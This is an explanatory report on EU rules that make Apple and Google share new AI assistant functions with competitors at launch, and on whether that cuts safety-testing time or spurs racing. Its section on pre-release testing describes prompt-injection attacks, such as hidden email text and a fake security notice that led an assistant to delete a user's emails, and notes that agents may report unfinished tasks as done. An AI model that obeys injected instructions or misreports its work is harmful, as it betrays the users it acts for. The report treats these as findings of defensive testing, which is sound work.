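# Mandated sharing of new AI functions: effects on safety testing time and racing

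## What is shared, what is tested, and the two questions

A simultaneity duty legally requires a company to give competitors a new function no later than its own products get it. Regulators impose such duties on companies that own a platform their competitors also depend on, such as a phone's operating system. The best-known examples come from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large platform companies. Since July 2026, these duties have covered functions for AI assistants.

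AI developers use the time before a release to look for ways a new function could do harm. A rule about when competitors get the function might shorten that time, and it might also change how much a developer gains by hurrying. Whether it has either effect depends on what happens to a function before the public gets it and on exactly what competitors receive.

### From prototype to release

An assistant that can operate other apps is a good example, because three companies have published details of how they released theirs. When a user asks for a ride home, the assistant opens the ride-hailing app, fills in the destination and leaves the final tap to the user. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes this process as a loop. The model receives the request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, and replies with one action, such as clicking or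 typing text. Software on the device carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The loop repeats until the task is done, or until the user or a safety check stops it.

Google previewed this ability for its assistant, Gemini, in a Project Astra demonstration at its developer conference in May 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* (2026). By October 2025, Google's own teams were using a model of this kind to test software, early-access customers were trying it, and Google DeepMind had opened a preview to developers. Phone owners got the ability in March 2026.

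In the meantime, testers look for three kinds of failure. One is misuse, where the user asks for something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test with 112 such tasks on an isolated computer, including covert surveillance and spreading harmful content. Without extra safeguards, the model refused about 86% of them, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had refused about 94%.

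Unintended actions are mistakes the assistant makes during an honest task. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, buy something without permission or report a task as finished when it is not. One way to test for this is to count how often the assistant asks before it acts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI believes the 91% understates the true rate because of flaws in the test.

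The third failure is hijacking, which the industry calls prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or an app, and the assistant treats them as if they came from its user. In Anthropic's example, white text on an email's white background tells the assistant to forward confidential messages to a stranger. OpenAI's agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions on web pages in 95% of cases when it used its visual browser. It scored 67% when the attack tried to make it fetch sensitive data, compared with 75% for one of its predecessors on the same test. A newer model can be weaker than an older one against a particular attack, so developers have to repeat these tests for each version.

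Internal testing starts while the model is still in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists automated and human checks throughout training, deliberate attacks by specialist teams ("red-teaming"), an assessment by evaluators who did not develop the model, and a review before release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now also keeps some models from its own staff until they pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developer intends. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) shows what internal testing can find. Testers made 123 attempts to hijack an assistant that works in a web browser, and 23.6% succeeded. In one, an email posed as a security notice from the user's employer, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%.

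Outside testers bring skills and ideas that the developer's staff may lack. OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, and the centre's team later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with a hijacking attack, the team could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in rounds from May to August 2025. The institute probed prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute probed them again, which produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July, so some of the outside testing came before release and some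 after.

Such testing has not yet produced a model that resists every attack. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that over 400 people in a public contest made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

The next step is a limited beta with a small number of real users. Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers because it said its own tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit and the malicious content they meet. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced a beta limited to two families of phones, to the United States and Korea, and to food, grocery and ride-hailing apps. Gemini pauses for the user to finalise a transaction, and the user can watch the task live and take over. Google said in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) that the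 preview was meant to get feedback while it refined the underlying software.

General release then tends to come in steps. Anthropic widened its beta in November 2025, after new tests with an automated attacker. Against that attacker, an older model with the original safeguards had failed 10.7% of the time, and the newest model with improved safeguards failed 1.4% of the time. By August 2026 the product was open to all paying customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By then the company had a harder test, with attacks from professional red-teamers. On this test, the newest model from November 2025, with the strongest safeguards of that time, failed 16.7% of the time. The 2026 models, with all safeguards on, failed between zero and 0.3% of the time. A good score therefore depends as much on which attacks the testers had thought of as on the product, and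 some attacks are discovered only after release.

Google's function has spread more slowly. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, traced its growth from six apps in March 2026 to more than 40 in July and 114 in November, when Google announced its expansion to Britain, India and Japan. Gemini can still operate only the apps on a list that Google keeps on its servers.

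### Lead time and its two parts

Lead time is how long a firm is ahead of its rivals. The firm can use part of it as a testing window, which is the time between having a working version of a function and releasing it. During this window, the firm can test the function in private. The lead time left after release is the exclusive period, when only the firm's own products have the function.

Suppose a firm has a working version on 5 January 2026, and its nearest rival will have an equivalent on the market 20 weeks later, on 25 May. The firm tests for 6 weeks and releases on 16 February. It then has 14 weeks alone on the market. Writing *L* for lead time, *T* for the testing window and *E* for the exclusive period:

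*L* = *T* + *E*, or 20 = 6 + 14.

As long as the rival's release date doesn't change, the firm loses a week alone on the market for every extra week it tests. If it tested for the full 20 weeks, it would release on the same day as its rival.

In actual releases, the line between *T* and *E* is less clear. During a limited beta, the firm is still testing, though no longer in private, and some customers already have the function. Whether those weeks count as *T* or *E* depends on how release is defined, which is a legal question under a simultaneity duty. A long testing window also doesn't necessarily mean a lot of safety testing, since engineers may spend much of it on speed, design or cost.

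### Sharing access and sharing technology

In the example, the firm is ahead because its rival needs 20 more weeks to build the function. A platform owner can also be ahead because it controls the device. On Android, Computer Control is the software that lets an assistant operate other apps. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant can use this software only if the phone's manufacturer preinstalled the assistant and it holds a special permission. An assistant that the user downloads cannot use it, however capable it is.

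Google's rivals also had the technology. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering computer-using agents through a 2024 beta programme. In October 2025 Google DeepMind compared its new model with Anthropic's on AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks in Android apps. Google's model completed 69.7% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 62.1%. The two performed fairly similarly in the laboratory, but Claude had no access on an actual phone. This kind of exclusive period has no natural end, because it lasts until the platform's owner or a regulator opens the access point.

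Access sharing means letting rivals' products use the same device or platform functions as the owner's products. For example, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* require Google to open screen automation on Android to competing assistants by 1 August 2027, and to offer them later additions at the same time as its own services get them. Competitors still have to supply an assistant that can carry out the tasks. The same decision lets rivals send requests to the small AI models that Google installs on phones. This is also access sharing, because rivals get the models' answers but not the means to build such models.

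Technology sharing gives rivals the means to build the capability themselves, such as patents, know-how or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For example, the 1956 settlement of a US antitrust case required the telephone company AT&T to license its existing patents for free. For AI, the equivalent would be an order to hand over Gemini's weights or the methods Google used to train it.

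Most mathematical models of an AI race describe developers whose technology is more or less advanced, and are used to predict how careful each will be. Studies of compulsory licences examine what happened after the state granted or ordered permission for firms to use a protected technology, whether or not its owner agreed. Neither applies directly to a rule that opens an access point on a phone but leaves every developer's technology unchanged. Research on how firms profit from being first is more relevant, because an access duty takes away time alone on the market. If lawmakers ordered developers to share weights or training methods, the race models and licensing studies would become the more direct evidence.

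### The two questions

Both questions compare a developer under a simultaneity duty with the same developer under no such duty.

1. Does the duty shorten the testing window?
2. Does the duty raise the racing incentive, which is the gain a developer expects from releasing sooner at the cost of less testing?

The two questions can have different answers. In the example above, the firm could cut its testing from 6 weeks to 4 and have 16 weeks alone on the market instead of 14. Its racing incentive is the value of those two extra weeks minus the expected cost of any failure that two more weeks of testing would have caught. This incentive can grow while the testing window stays at 6 weeks, for instance because company policy fixes its length. The window can also shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a legal deadline.

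A duty could affect the window or the incentive by four routes:

- **The date of release.** A company that must serve its competitors on launch day has to prepare documentation and technical access for them first. It may put off its own launch, which would lengthen the testing window, or keep to its date and take the time out of testing.
- **The profit from being first.** Economists use the word appropriability for the extent to which an innovator, and not its imitators, earns the profit from an innovation. If rivals get the function on the same day, an early release no longer buys time alone on the market, and one reason to hurry is gone. The function may also earn less, which leaves less money for building and testing it.
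- **The capability gap.** This is how far the leading developer's technology is ahead of the next one's. A developer with a wide lead can afford a delay that would cost a narrow leader its place. Technology sharing narrows the gap at once. Access sharing could do so only slowly, for example if rivals earn more from their assistants and put the money into research.
- **The number of parties that hold the function.** Every additional assistant that can operate a user's apps is another product that somebody has to secure against misuse, mistakes and hijacking, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause harm. More developers working on the same function may also find more of its flaws.

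## What EU law makes Apple and Google share, and how they responded

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to gatekeepers, large platform companies designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Commission uses thresholds for turnover and number of users. It designated Apple and Google in September 2023, and both have had to follow the rules since 7 March 2024. Their phone operating systems, iOS and Android, are among the services the law covers. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

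The simultaneity duty comes from Article 6(7) of this law and from decisions in which the Commission has applied the article to particular functions.

### Article 6(7) clause by clause

Article 6(7) requires interoperability, which means that competitors' products must be able to work with a phone's operating system in the same way the gatekeeper's own products do. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), competitors get access to the same features that the gatekeeper's own services or hardware can use. The requirement covers every hardware or software feature that the operating system controls, from the microphone to the software that lets an assistant operate other apps.

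Apple reads the article more narrowly. In comments on the Commission's draft measures for Google, Apple (2026) argued that the article covers only existing features that the gatekeeper uses for its own separate services. On that reading, a gatekeeper need not build anything new or support a use it does not pursue itself.

The access must be effective, which the Commission takes to mean as effective as the gatekeeper's own, without extra settings or steps for the user. The European Commission's *For public consultation in case DMA.100203* (2024) sets out draft measures for Apple. Under the draft, another company's headphones would have to pair with an iPhone as quickly as Apple's, and after the same number of prompts. Apple would also have to give them equal treatment in data speed and energy use.

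Access is also free of charge, and the draft ruled out indirect fees. Apple objects that this lets competitors free-ride on years of investment. It wrote that the DMA "is not a compulsory licensing regime for advanced OSes and AI capabilities", but sharing access doesn't require that kind of licence.

The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the Commission interpreted this exception narrowly in Apple's case. The Commission held that EU lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and user data protection as separate justifications. It also held that a gatekeeper cannot exclude outsiders merely because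 it does not trust them, since nobody else can verify that trust.

Under the draft measures for Apple, a safeguard also could not count as strictly necessary if it set a higher integrity standard for competitors than Apple set for its own products. Under such a rule, a gatekeeper can require competitors to pass a demanding security test only if it holds its own product to the same standard.

Article 6(7) sets no dates. The timing rule is in the Commission's decisions.

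### The 2025 decisions on the iPhone

A specification decision is a binding Commission decision that spells out how a gatekeeper must meet a DMA duty. It does not establish a breach and carries no fine. The procedure takes six months. Halfway through, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and publishes draft measures for comment.

On 19 March 2025 the Commission adopted two such decisions for Apple. One covers nine features that connect an iPhone to other devices. For example, Apple must let other companies' watches show the images in an iPhone's notifications and let the wearer choose from the reply options, which only an Apple Watch could do before. None of the nine features is an AI function, but the decision contains an early version of the simultaneity duty, because it requires Apple to give competitors any new functionalities of these features "once they become available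 to Apple".

Almost everything in this decision is access sharing. The draft included one small, possible case of technology sharing, for fast wireless links between devices. Apple could either open AWDL, its own wireless protocol, and give manufacturers the specifications to support it, or adopt a standard called Wi-Fi Aware. The final timetable refers only to Wi-Fi Aware.

The other decision governs how Apple handles developers' requests for access to further features. According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible. It then has 6, 12 or 18 months to develop a solution, depending on complexity, and no more than 24 months in total. When Apple improves its own version of a feature, it must give competitors the improvement at the same time.

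According to Competition Wave (2025), a competition-law blog, these long periods apply only to features that existed when the Commission adopted the decision, and Apple should make anything newer interoperable by design, without waiting for a request. If this reading is right, Apple can take up to two years to open an old feature but has no such allowance for a new one, which matters for the later dispute about its AI assistant.

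### The 2026 decision on Android

The Commission opened its case on AI assistants on Android on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 Android features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a certification first.

| Android feature | What a competing assistant gets | May Google require certification? |
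|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | The user can open the assistant with the button or navigation bar | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | The user can call it with its own wake word, even when the display is off | No |
| Centralised access to apps' data | It can search, in one place, data that apps store on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can use screen contents or location to make suggestions unprompted | Yes |
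| Ambient data | It receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | It can carry out tasks that apps offer to assistants, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate apps in a separate virtual window, as a user would | Yes |
| System integration | It can change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
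| System-level on-device models | It can send requests to AI models already on the phone, with the same performance as Google's services get | No |
| On-device model implementation | It can install and run its own models under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | It can keep working while the user is not looking at it | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on Android phones that other companies make. It also has to supply documentation and technical help, and let developers test the access before they offer it to users. The user has to consent in every case.

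Google must share existing functions by the release of Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest, except that it has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The simultaneity duty applies to any functionality that Google later adds to one of the 11 features, but not to a wholly new feature. For new features, the European Commission says Google remains responsible for complying with its general duty of interoperability. A lot could therefore depend on whether a new ability counts as an addition to an existing feature, such as screen automation, or as a feature of its own.

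The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced a second decision on the same day, about search data. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised data from its search engine with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. Google may charge for the data under a set formula. This goes further than opening a function on a phone, because competitors can use the data to improve their own search technology. However, Google does not have to share its search engine or AI models. The timing rule for new Android functions comes only from the Android decision.

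### What changed between the draft and the final text

The most important addition to the final decision was the certification scheme, which lets Google set eligibility conditions for the five features marked in the table. An assistant must, for example, be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts on its own. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking the assistant's resilience. In May 2026, Apple had complained that the draft relied on consent screens and gave Google no way to shut out a company with a record of ignoring safety. It warned especially about hijacking and argued that only the operating system can enforce safeguards across all apps.

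Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications for certification. Google and independent bodies certify the assistants and must finish each assessment within four weeks. A developer that applied on 1 May could have an answer by 29 May, about nine weeks before the August deadline. Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

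A Wolters Kluwer article argues that Google's role in certification contradicts the Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper assess competitors one by one. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and chooses the body that hears appeals. The article's preferred explanation is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than watches and headphones. The choice of features is consistent with this, because all five let an assistant draw on information from across the phone or act on the user's behalf, and an attacker would want to hijack those abilities. The article also points out that these features have the greatest competitive value.

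However, the restricted list omits live microphone and camera input, so Google cannot require certification for access to it. Protection for that input comes from user consent and any measures Google can justify under the general integrity exception.

The deadlines also moved from early 2027 in the draft to August 2027, and to August 2028 for simultaneous wake words. The number of features fell from 13 in the draft to 11, although Wolters Kluwer counts 12. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) had proposed letting any app contribute to the suggestions Android shows its users. This is no longer a separate feature, though assistants can still make their own suggestions. Access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, now comes under structured integration.

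Two less visible changes make Google's compliance harder to check. The draft would often have required Google to open a specific software interface (API), which outsiders can call and test, but for several features the final text describes only the result Google must achieve. Google must also now routinely supply public versions only of its progress reports on finished features, though the Commission can ask for public versions of the others.

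Apple had also gained time in its own case. The 2024 draft would have required notifications, background execution and automatic audio switching by the end of 2025. The final decision gave Apple until 1 June 2026 to complete its work on notifications, until the end of 2026 for background execution, and until 1 June 2027 for the last part of audio switching. In both cases the Commission set later dates after hearing from the company and the public. Some of the extra time may reflect real engineering problems, but granting it also gives a gatekeeper a reason to argue for more.

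### What starts the clock

Under both the Apple and Google decisions, the duty to share a function starts when the gatekeeper's own products get it, not when the gatekeeper invents it. Google could work on a new kind of screen automation for two years without having to share it with competitors, as long as Gemini does not yet have it on users' phones.

The wording is less clear about betas and internal use. Apple must share new functions "once they become available to Apple", and Google must share them when they become accessible to its own services "on the device". Read literally, "the device" includes a phone used for internal testing. Neither the summary of the Apple decision nor the Commission's questions and answers on the Google decision defines "available" or "accessible".

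The draft measures for Apple give the best indication of what the Commission had in mind, because they divide the process into three steps:

1. Apple tells competitors about a new functionality as soon as it decides to add it.
2. Apple gives them a beta version and documentation as soon as it has a "sufficiently stable" implementation.
3. Apple makes the finished solution available to them no later than any Apple device gets the functionality.

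Suppose Apple decides on 1 March to add a new kind of notification to its watch, has a stable version on 1 June and releases it to customers on 15 September. Under the draft, other watchmakers would hear about it in March, receive a beta in June and get the final version by 15 September. Apple would still have about 15 weeks to test it, but competitors would be trying out their access during the same weeks. They would also have learned of the plan more than six months before Apple's customers did.

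Since step 2 comes before step 3, a stable internal version alone cannot have counted as availability. Internal testing would therefore not have triggered the duty to release, though it could have triggered the duty to provide a beta. The final timetable for Apple also separates betas from releases. For automatic pairing, a beta is due by the end of 2025 and a version for end users by 1 June 2026.

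The Commission says that Google must let developers test their access, including through beta testing. It does not mention a duty to announce a function as soon as Google decides to build it. A limited public beta is the hardest case. If Gemini has a new ability on the phones of 10,000 volunteers, Google's own service can use that ability on those phones. The requirement of equal conditions suggests that competitors should be able to run a beta too, but not necessarily that they must be able to reach all users.

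The duty applies to what a gatekeeper offers in the EU, which reduces the problem. A company can run a beta in the United States and share nothing in Europe until it launches there. Apple appears to have been cautious. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) states that developers located in the EU cannot even test the new assistant's features for their iPhone apps.

### Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI

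On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that it would not be available on the iPhone or iPad in the EU. It would not be available on the Apple Watch there either, because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it. EU customers would still get Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems do not fall under the interoperability duty.

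Apple blamed the Commission's reading of Article 6(7). Apple said that as soon as Siri AI was available in the EU, it would have to give any competing assistant direct access to users' private data and the ability to control other apps. It pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. The public hijacking contest showed that this danger is real, but Siri AI faces it too, so it is not a reason to require an intermediary only for competitors.

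Apple proposed a Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between competing assistants and the phone. Its comments on the Google case describe what seems to be the same idea. When a user asks a competing assistant to do something, the assistant passes the request to an agent that belongs to the operating system. That agent checks the request against the system's protections and what the user asked for, then carries it out. Users could open a competing assistant in the same ways as Apple's own, but the assistant would get no raw access to their data or apps.

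When Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) discussed the plan in July, Apple had not published the details needed to judge whether it would be equally effective. If the agent understood requests poorly, or refused too many of them, every competing assistant on the iPhone would work badly. The blog, which is generally critical of the DMA, doubted that the Commission would accept the plan, given how much direct access it had just demanded from Google.

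The open dispute was about timing. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption "instead of trying to find a suitable, compliant solution" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). During that time, no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Regnier called EU law non-negotiable and said the decision not to launch was Apple's alone.

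Apple described the 18 months as a phased introduction of a safe system, while the Commission described them as an exclusive period for Siri AI, which a simultaneity duty rules out. The Commission has the better legal argument on the wording of the decisions so far, since neither decision lets a gatekeeper launch new functionality first and share it later. Neither side has published enough technical information to show whether competitors could have safe access sooner. The Commission's side did not dismiss security altogether. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Regnier as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met essential EU privacy and security standards.

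Regnier also said that Siri AI is "powered by Google". If so, Apple's advantage over other assistants on the iPhone comes more from its control of the phone than from AI technology that nobody else has.

Talks continued over the summer. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on 30 June between Apple's chief executive and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) noted that the Commission had published its own account of the delay, which differed considerably from Apple's. Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October with new languages for Siri AI (MacRumors, 2026). Apple's list of announcements from then to 18 November included no launch of Siri AI on EU iPhones (Apple, 2026).

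Siri AI was the third large AI function to reach EU iPhones late or not at all. Apple also blamed the DMA for the two earlier delays. The first was to Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of AI functions, and *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. The second, a year later, was to Live Translation, which translates a conversation through Apple's AirPods earphones.

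| Function | Release outside the EU | Release on EU iPhones | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 (United States) | April 2025 | About 6 months |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months |
| Siri AI | Autumn 2026 | No date announced by mid-November 2026 | Open |

Apple has complied with the DMA in other areas. According to the CADE Project's *Commission welcomes Apple's iOS interoperability changes*, a beta of iOS 26.3 let headphones from other manufacturers pair with an iPhone when the user holds them nearby. This was one of the nine features in the 2025 decision, and Apple's own headphones had long offered it. Apple has opened some existing functions while holding back new ones. Daring Fireball could not recall a case in which Apple had removed an existing function from the EU because of the law.

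### Google's decision to launch first

Google had put Gemini on Android phones before the Commission specified what Google must share. Google criticised the Commission's decision but did not announce that it would withdraw the assistant. The company's lawyer Kent Walker said that the rulings "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans", Foo reported for Reuters. Walker added that Google had repeatedly offered solutions that would protect users and satisfy the law.

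Launching first gave Google an advantage that the Commission refused to give Apple. Gemini can keep functions that competitors lack for twelve and a half months, from the decision in July 2026 to the deadline in August 2027. For simultaneous wake words, competitors may have to wait more than two years. These periods are similar to the 18 months Apple asked for. The Commission presumably sees a difference between correcting an existing situation and allowing a new one to arise. A company comparing the two cases might still conclude that it is better to launch before the Commission has specified any requirements.

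That conclusion would be risky, because the general duty in Article 6(7) has applied to Google since March 2024, and a specification decision does not protect a company from a separate investigation that can end in a fine. Daring Fireball draws the opposite lesson from the two cases. It argues that removing Gemini from European phones would be awkward and unpopular because users already have it, whereas Apple can hold back something its customers have never had. The blog also claims that the Commission gives guidance only after a gatekeeper has shipped something, but the DMA lets a gatekeeper request a specification decision, so a company can at least ask for clarity before it launches.

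Daring Fireball predicts that Google will behave more like Apple with future functions. Google would have to build access for competitors into each one and would launch it elsewhere without waiting for that work, so EU users would get it late or never. The rollout of Gemini's ability to operate other apps is consistent with this prediction but does not confirm it. None of the five countries where Google has launched or announced the ability is in the EU. Google may be avoiding the duty to give competitors access, or it may be expanding one market at a time.

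According to the blog, the most likely outcome is that Google will build all the required access and no major assistant will use it, because it exists only on Android and only in the EU. The DMA also made Apple allow browsers with their own engines (the software that displays web pages), but according to the blog, no company has released one for the iPhone. If the same happened with assistants, Google would have done the required work while Gemini kept its exclusive functions in practice. But AI companies may have more reason to make the effort than browser makers did, since about 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

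Neither company's position is final. Google can ask the EU courts to review the July decision, but no challenge has become public. Apple challenged the 2025 decision on connected devices in the EU's General Court in May of that year. In July 2026 the same court ruled on two older Apple cases from 2023 in *Apple Inc v European Commission* (2026). One concerned the opening of a market investigation, which the Commission had since closed without designating Apple's messaging service, iMessage. Apple filed both cases before the Commission had specified any timing rule.

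### Safety, profit or bargaining

The contrast between the Mac and the iPhone is the best evidence that the duty affects release dates. The company, the assistant and the EU customers are the same on both. EU privacy law also protects Mac users, so it cannot easily explain why only the iPhone and iPad did not get Siri AI. Article 6(7) applies to the iPhone and iPad but not to the Mac, and Apple names it as the reason. This is compatible with Regnier's statement that the law prohibits no product, because Apple was free to launch Siri AI, but only together with access that it was unwilling or unable to provide.

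Apple's reasons for waiting are much harder to determine. Safe access for competing assistants may really take 18 months to build. Siri AI may also be worth less to Apple if competitors can match it on the iPhone from the first day. Or Apple may be withholding it to pressure the Commission. Withholding a popular function gives European customers a reason to oppose the law, and Apple publicly blamed Brussels on the day it introduced the product. It also sent the Commission detailed objections to the draft measures for Google, while stressing that those measures had no legal force for Apple.

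All three explanations predict a longer delay for Siri AI than for a translation function for earphones, so the length of the delays does not show which one is right. The engineering explanation predicts it because a full assistant is harder to open safely, and the other two because Siri AI is more valuable as a product and as a bargaining chip. The earlier functions reached the EU after three to six months. Apple may have needed that time to finish extra technical work, or the two sides may have reached an understanding.

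At least part of Siri AI's delay had causes other than the DMA. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American class action over the assistant's late launch, according to MacRumors.

Comparing Apple with Google gives weaker evidence than comparing the iPhone with the Mac. Apple makes both its phones and their software, and presents control over the whole device as part of its security. Google supplies Android to many manufacturers and uses it to distribute its own services. Google also had an assistant on the market when its case began, while Apple had not yet launched Siri AI. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences led one to launch and the other to wait.

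Launch dates are also weak evidence about testing. Apple may have used the extra months in Europe to look for dangerous behaviour, build access for competitors or negotiate, and it has not published how it divided the time. Siri AI was on sale outside the EU during those months, so any fault that more testing might have caught would already have reached users there.

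## Whether the duty takes testing time away directly

Siri AI shows that a simultaneity duty can move a release date. Whether the duty also takes weeks out of testing is a separate matter. The argument that it does is short:

1. A developer needs time to find dangerous faults in a new function.
2. The duty fixes when competitors get the function.
3. Therefore the developer has less time to test.

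The UK AI Security Institute's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards, which kept turning up flaws, support the first premise.

The second premise is ambiguous because a rule can set either a date, such as 1 August 2027, or an order of events. The simultaneity duty sets an order, requiring a gatekeeper to serve competitors no later than its own products. Suppose a working version exists on day *w*, the gatekeeper's own product gets the function on day *r*, and competitors get it on day *s*. The testing window is *T* = *r* − *w*, and the duty requires only that *s* ≤ *r*. The gatekeeper chooses *r*, so if it wants four more weeks of testing, it can postpone *r* by four weeks, and the limit on *s* moves with it.

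The firm in the earlier example had a working version on 5 January 2026 and planned to release it on 16 February, after six weeks of testing. The table shows how long it could test in private under three rules.

| Competitors must get the function by | Date in the example | Longest private test |
|---|---|---|
| The day the firm's own product gets it | 16 February, or any later day the firm picks | No limit |
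| The day the firm's staff start using it | 19 January | 2 weeks |
| A date that a regulator sets | 2 February | 4 weeks |

Under a release-day rule, the firm loses its exclusive period but keeps its testing window. It might still choose to test for more or less time, because the rule changes how much an early release is worth to it, but the rule does not require this. The argument that the duty directly takes away testing time does hold under the other two rules, because they cap private testing.

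### If the clock started at internal use

Many developers use their own staff as testers. At OpenAI, employees get some models after an alignment evaluation and before release. If internal use triggered the duty to share, the company would have to give competitors the function on the day its employees got it. It could finish all its other tests before that day, or skip the staff trial and rely on a small team of specialists. Either way, it would lose its easiest chance to see how people use the function in daily work before competitors get it.

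The draft measures for Apple count against this reading of the law, because they would give competitors a beta before the release. The final law may differ from a draft, but the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may use and change, complained that the final Apple decisions were less strict than the drafts (FSFE, 2025). If so, the final text is unlikely to set a stricter deadline than the drafts did.

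### When a regulator sets the date

The law already sets fixed dates for functions that a gatekeeper's own products had before the decision. Google must open the eleven Android features, apart from simultaneous wake words, by 1 August 2027, about 54 weeks after the decision of 16 July 2026. If Google needed 44 weeks to build the access, it would have 10 weeks to test it. If building took six weeks longer than planned, it would have four. Final testing comes at the end of a project, so when the deadline is fixed, any earlier delay leaves less time for it.

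Some of the deadlines first proposed for Apple were much tighter. The European Commission's draft would have required Apple to open the iPhone's contactless chip to other companies' devices in the first iOS release that came three months after the decision. Those devices could then have received payment credentials through the chip, a function criminals would like to abuse.

These dates limit the time for testing the access given to outsiders, but not for testing Gemini's own functions, which are already on the market. This is still a safety concern because a badly secured assistant could enter the phone through that access. Certification and the integrity exception give Google some protection.

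Alphabet and Google Ireland also asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The case does not suspend the decision, so Google has to keep working towards August 2027 unless the court orders otherwise.

### Deadlines in drug reviews

The most closely studied case of a deadline for safety work comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The limit was 6 months for urgent "priority" drugs and 12 months for others, and Congress shortened the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

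In a study published in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a US label, or left the market completely. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

After the FDA disputed the data, Carpenter released new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had missed many more. In the corrected data, near-deadline drugs were three times as likely as the others to have severe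 problems, down from almost five times. The result depends on few cases, roughly 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more drugs. They first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines were introduced, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines were introduced, the approval rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

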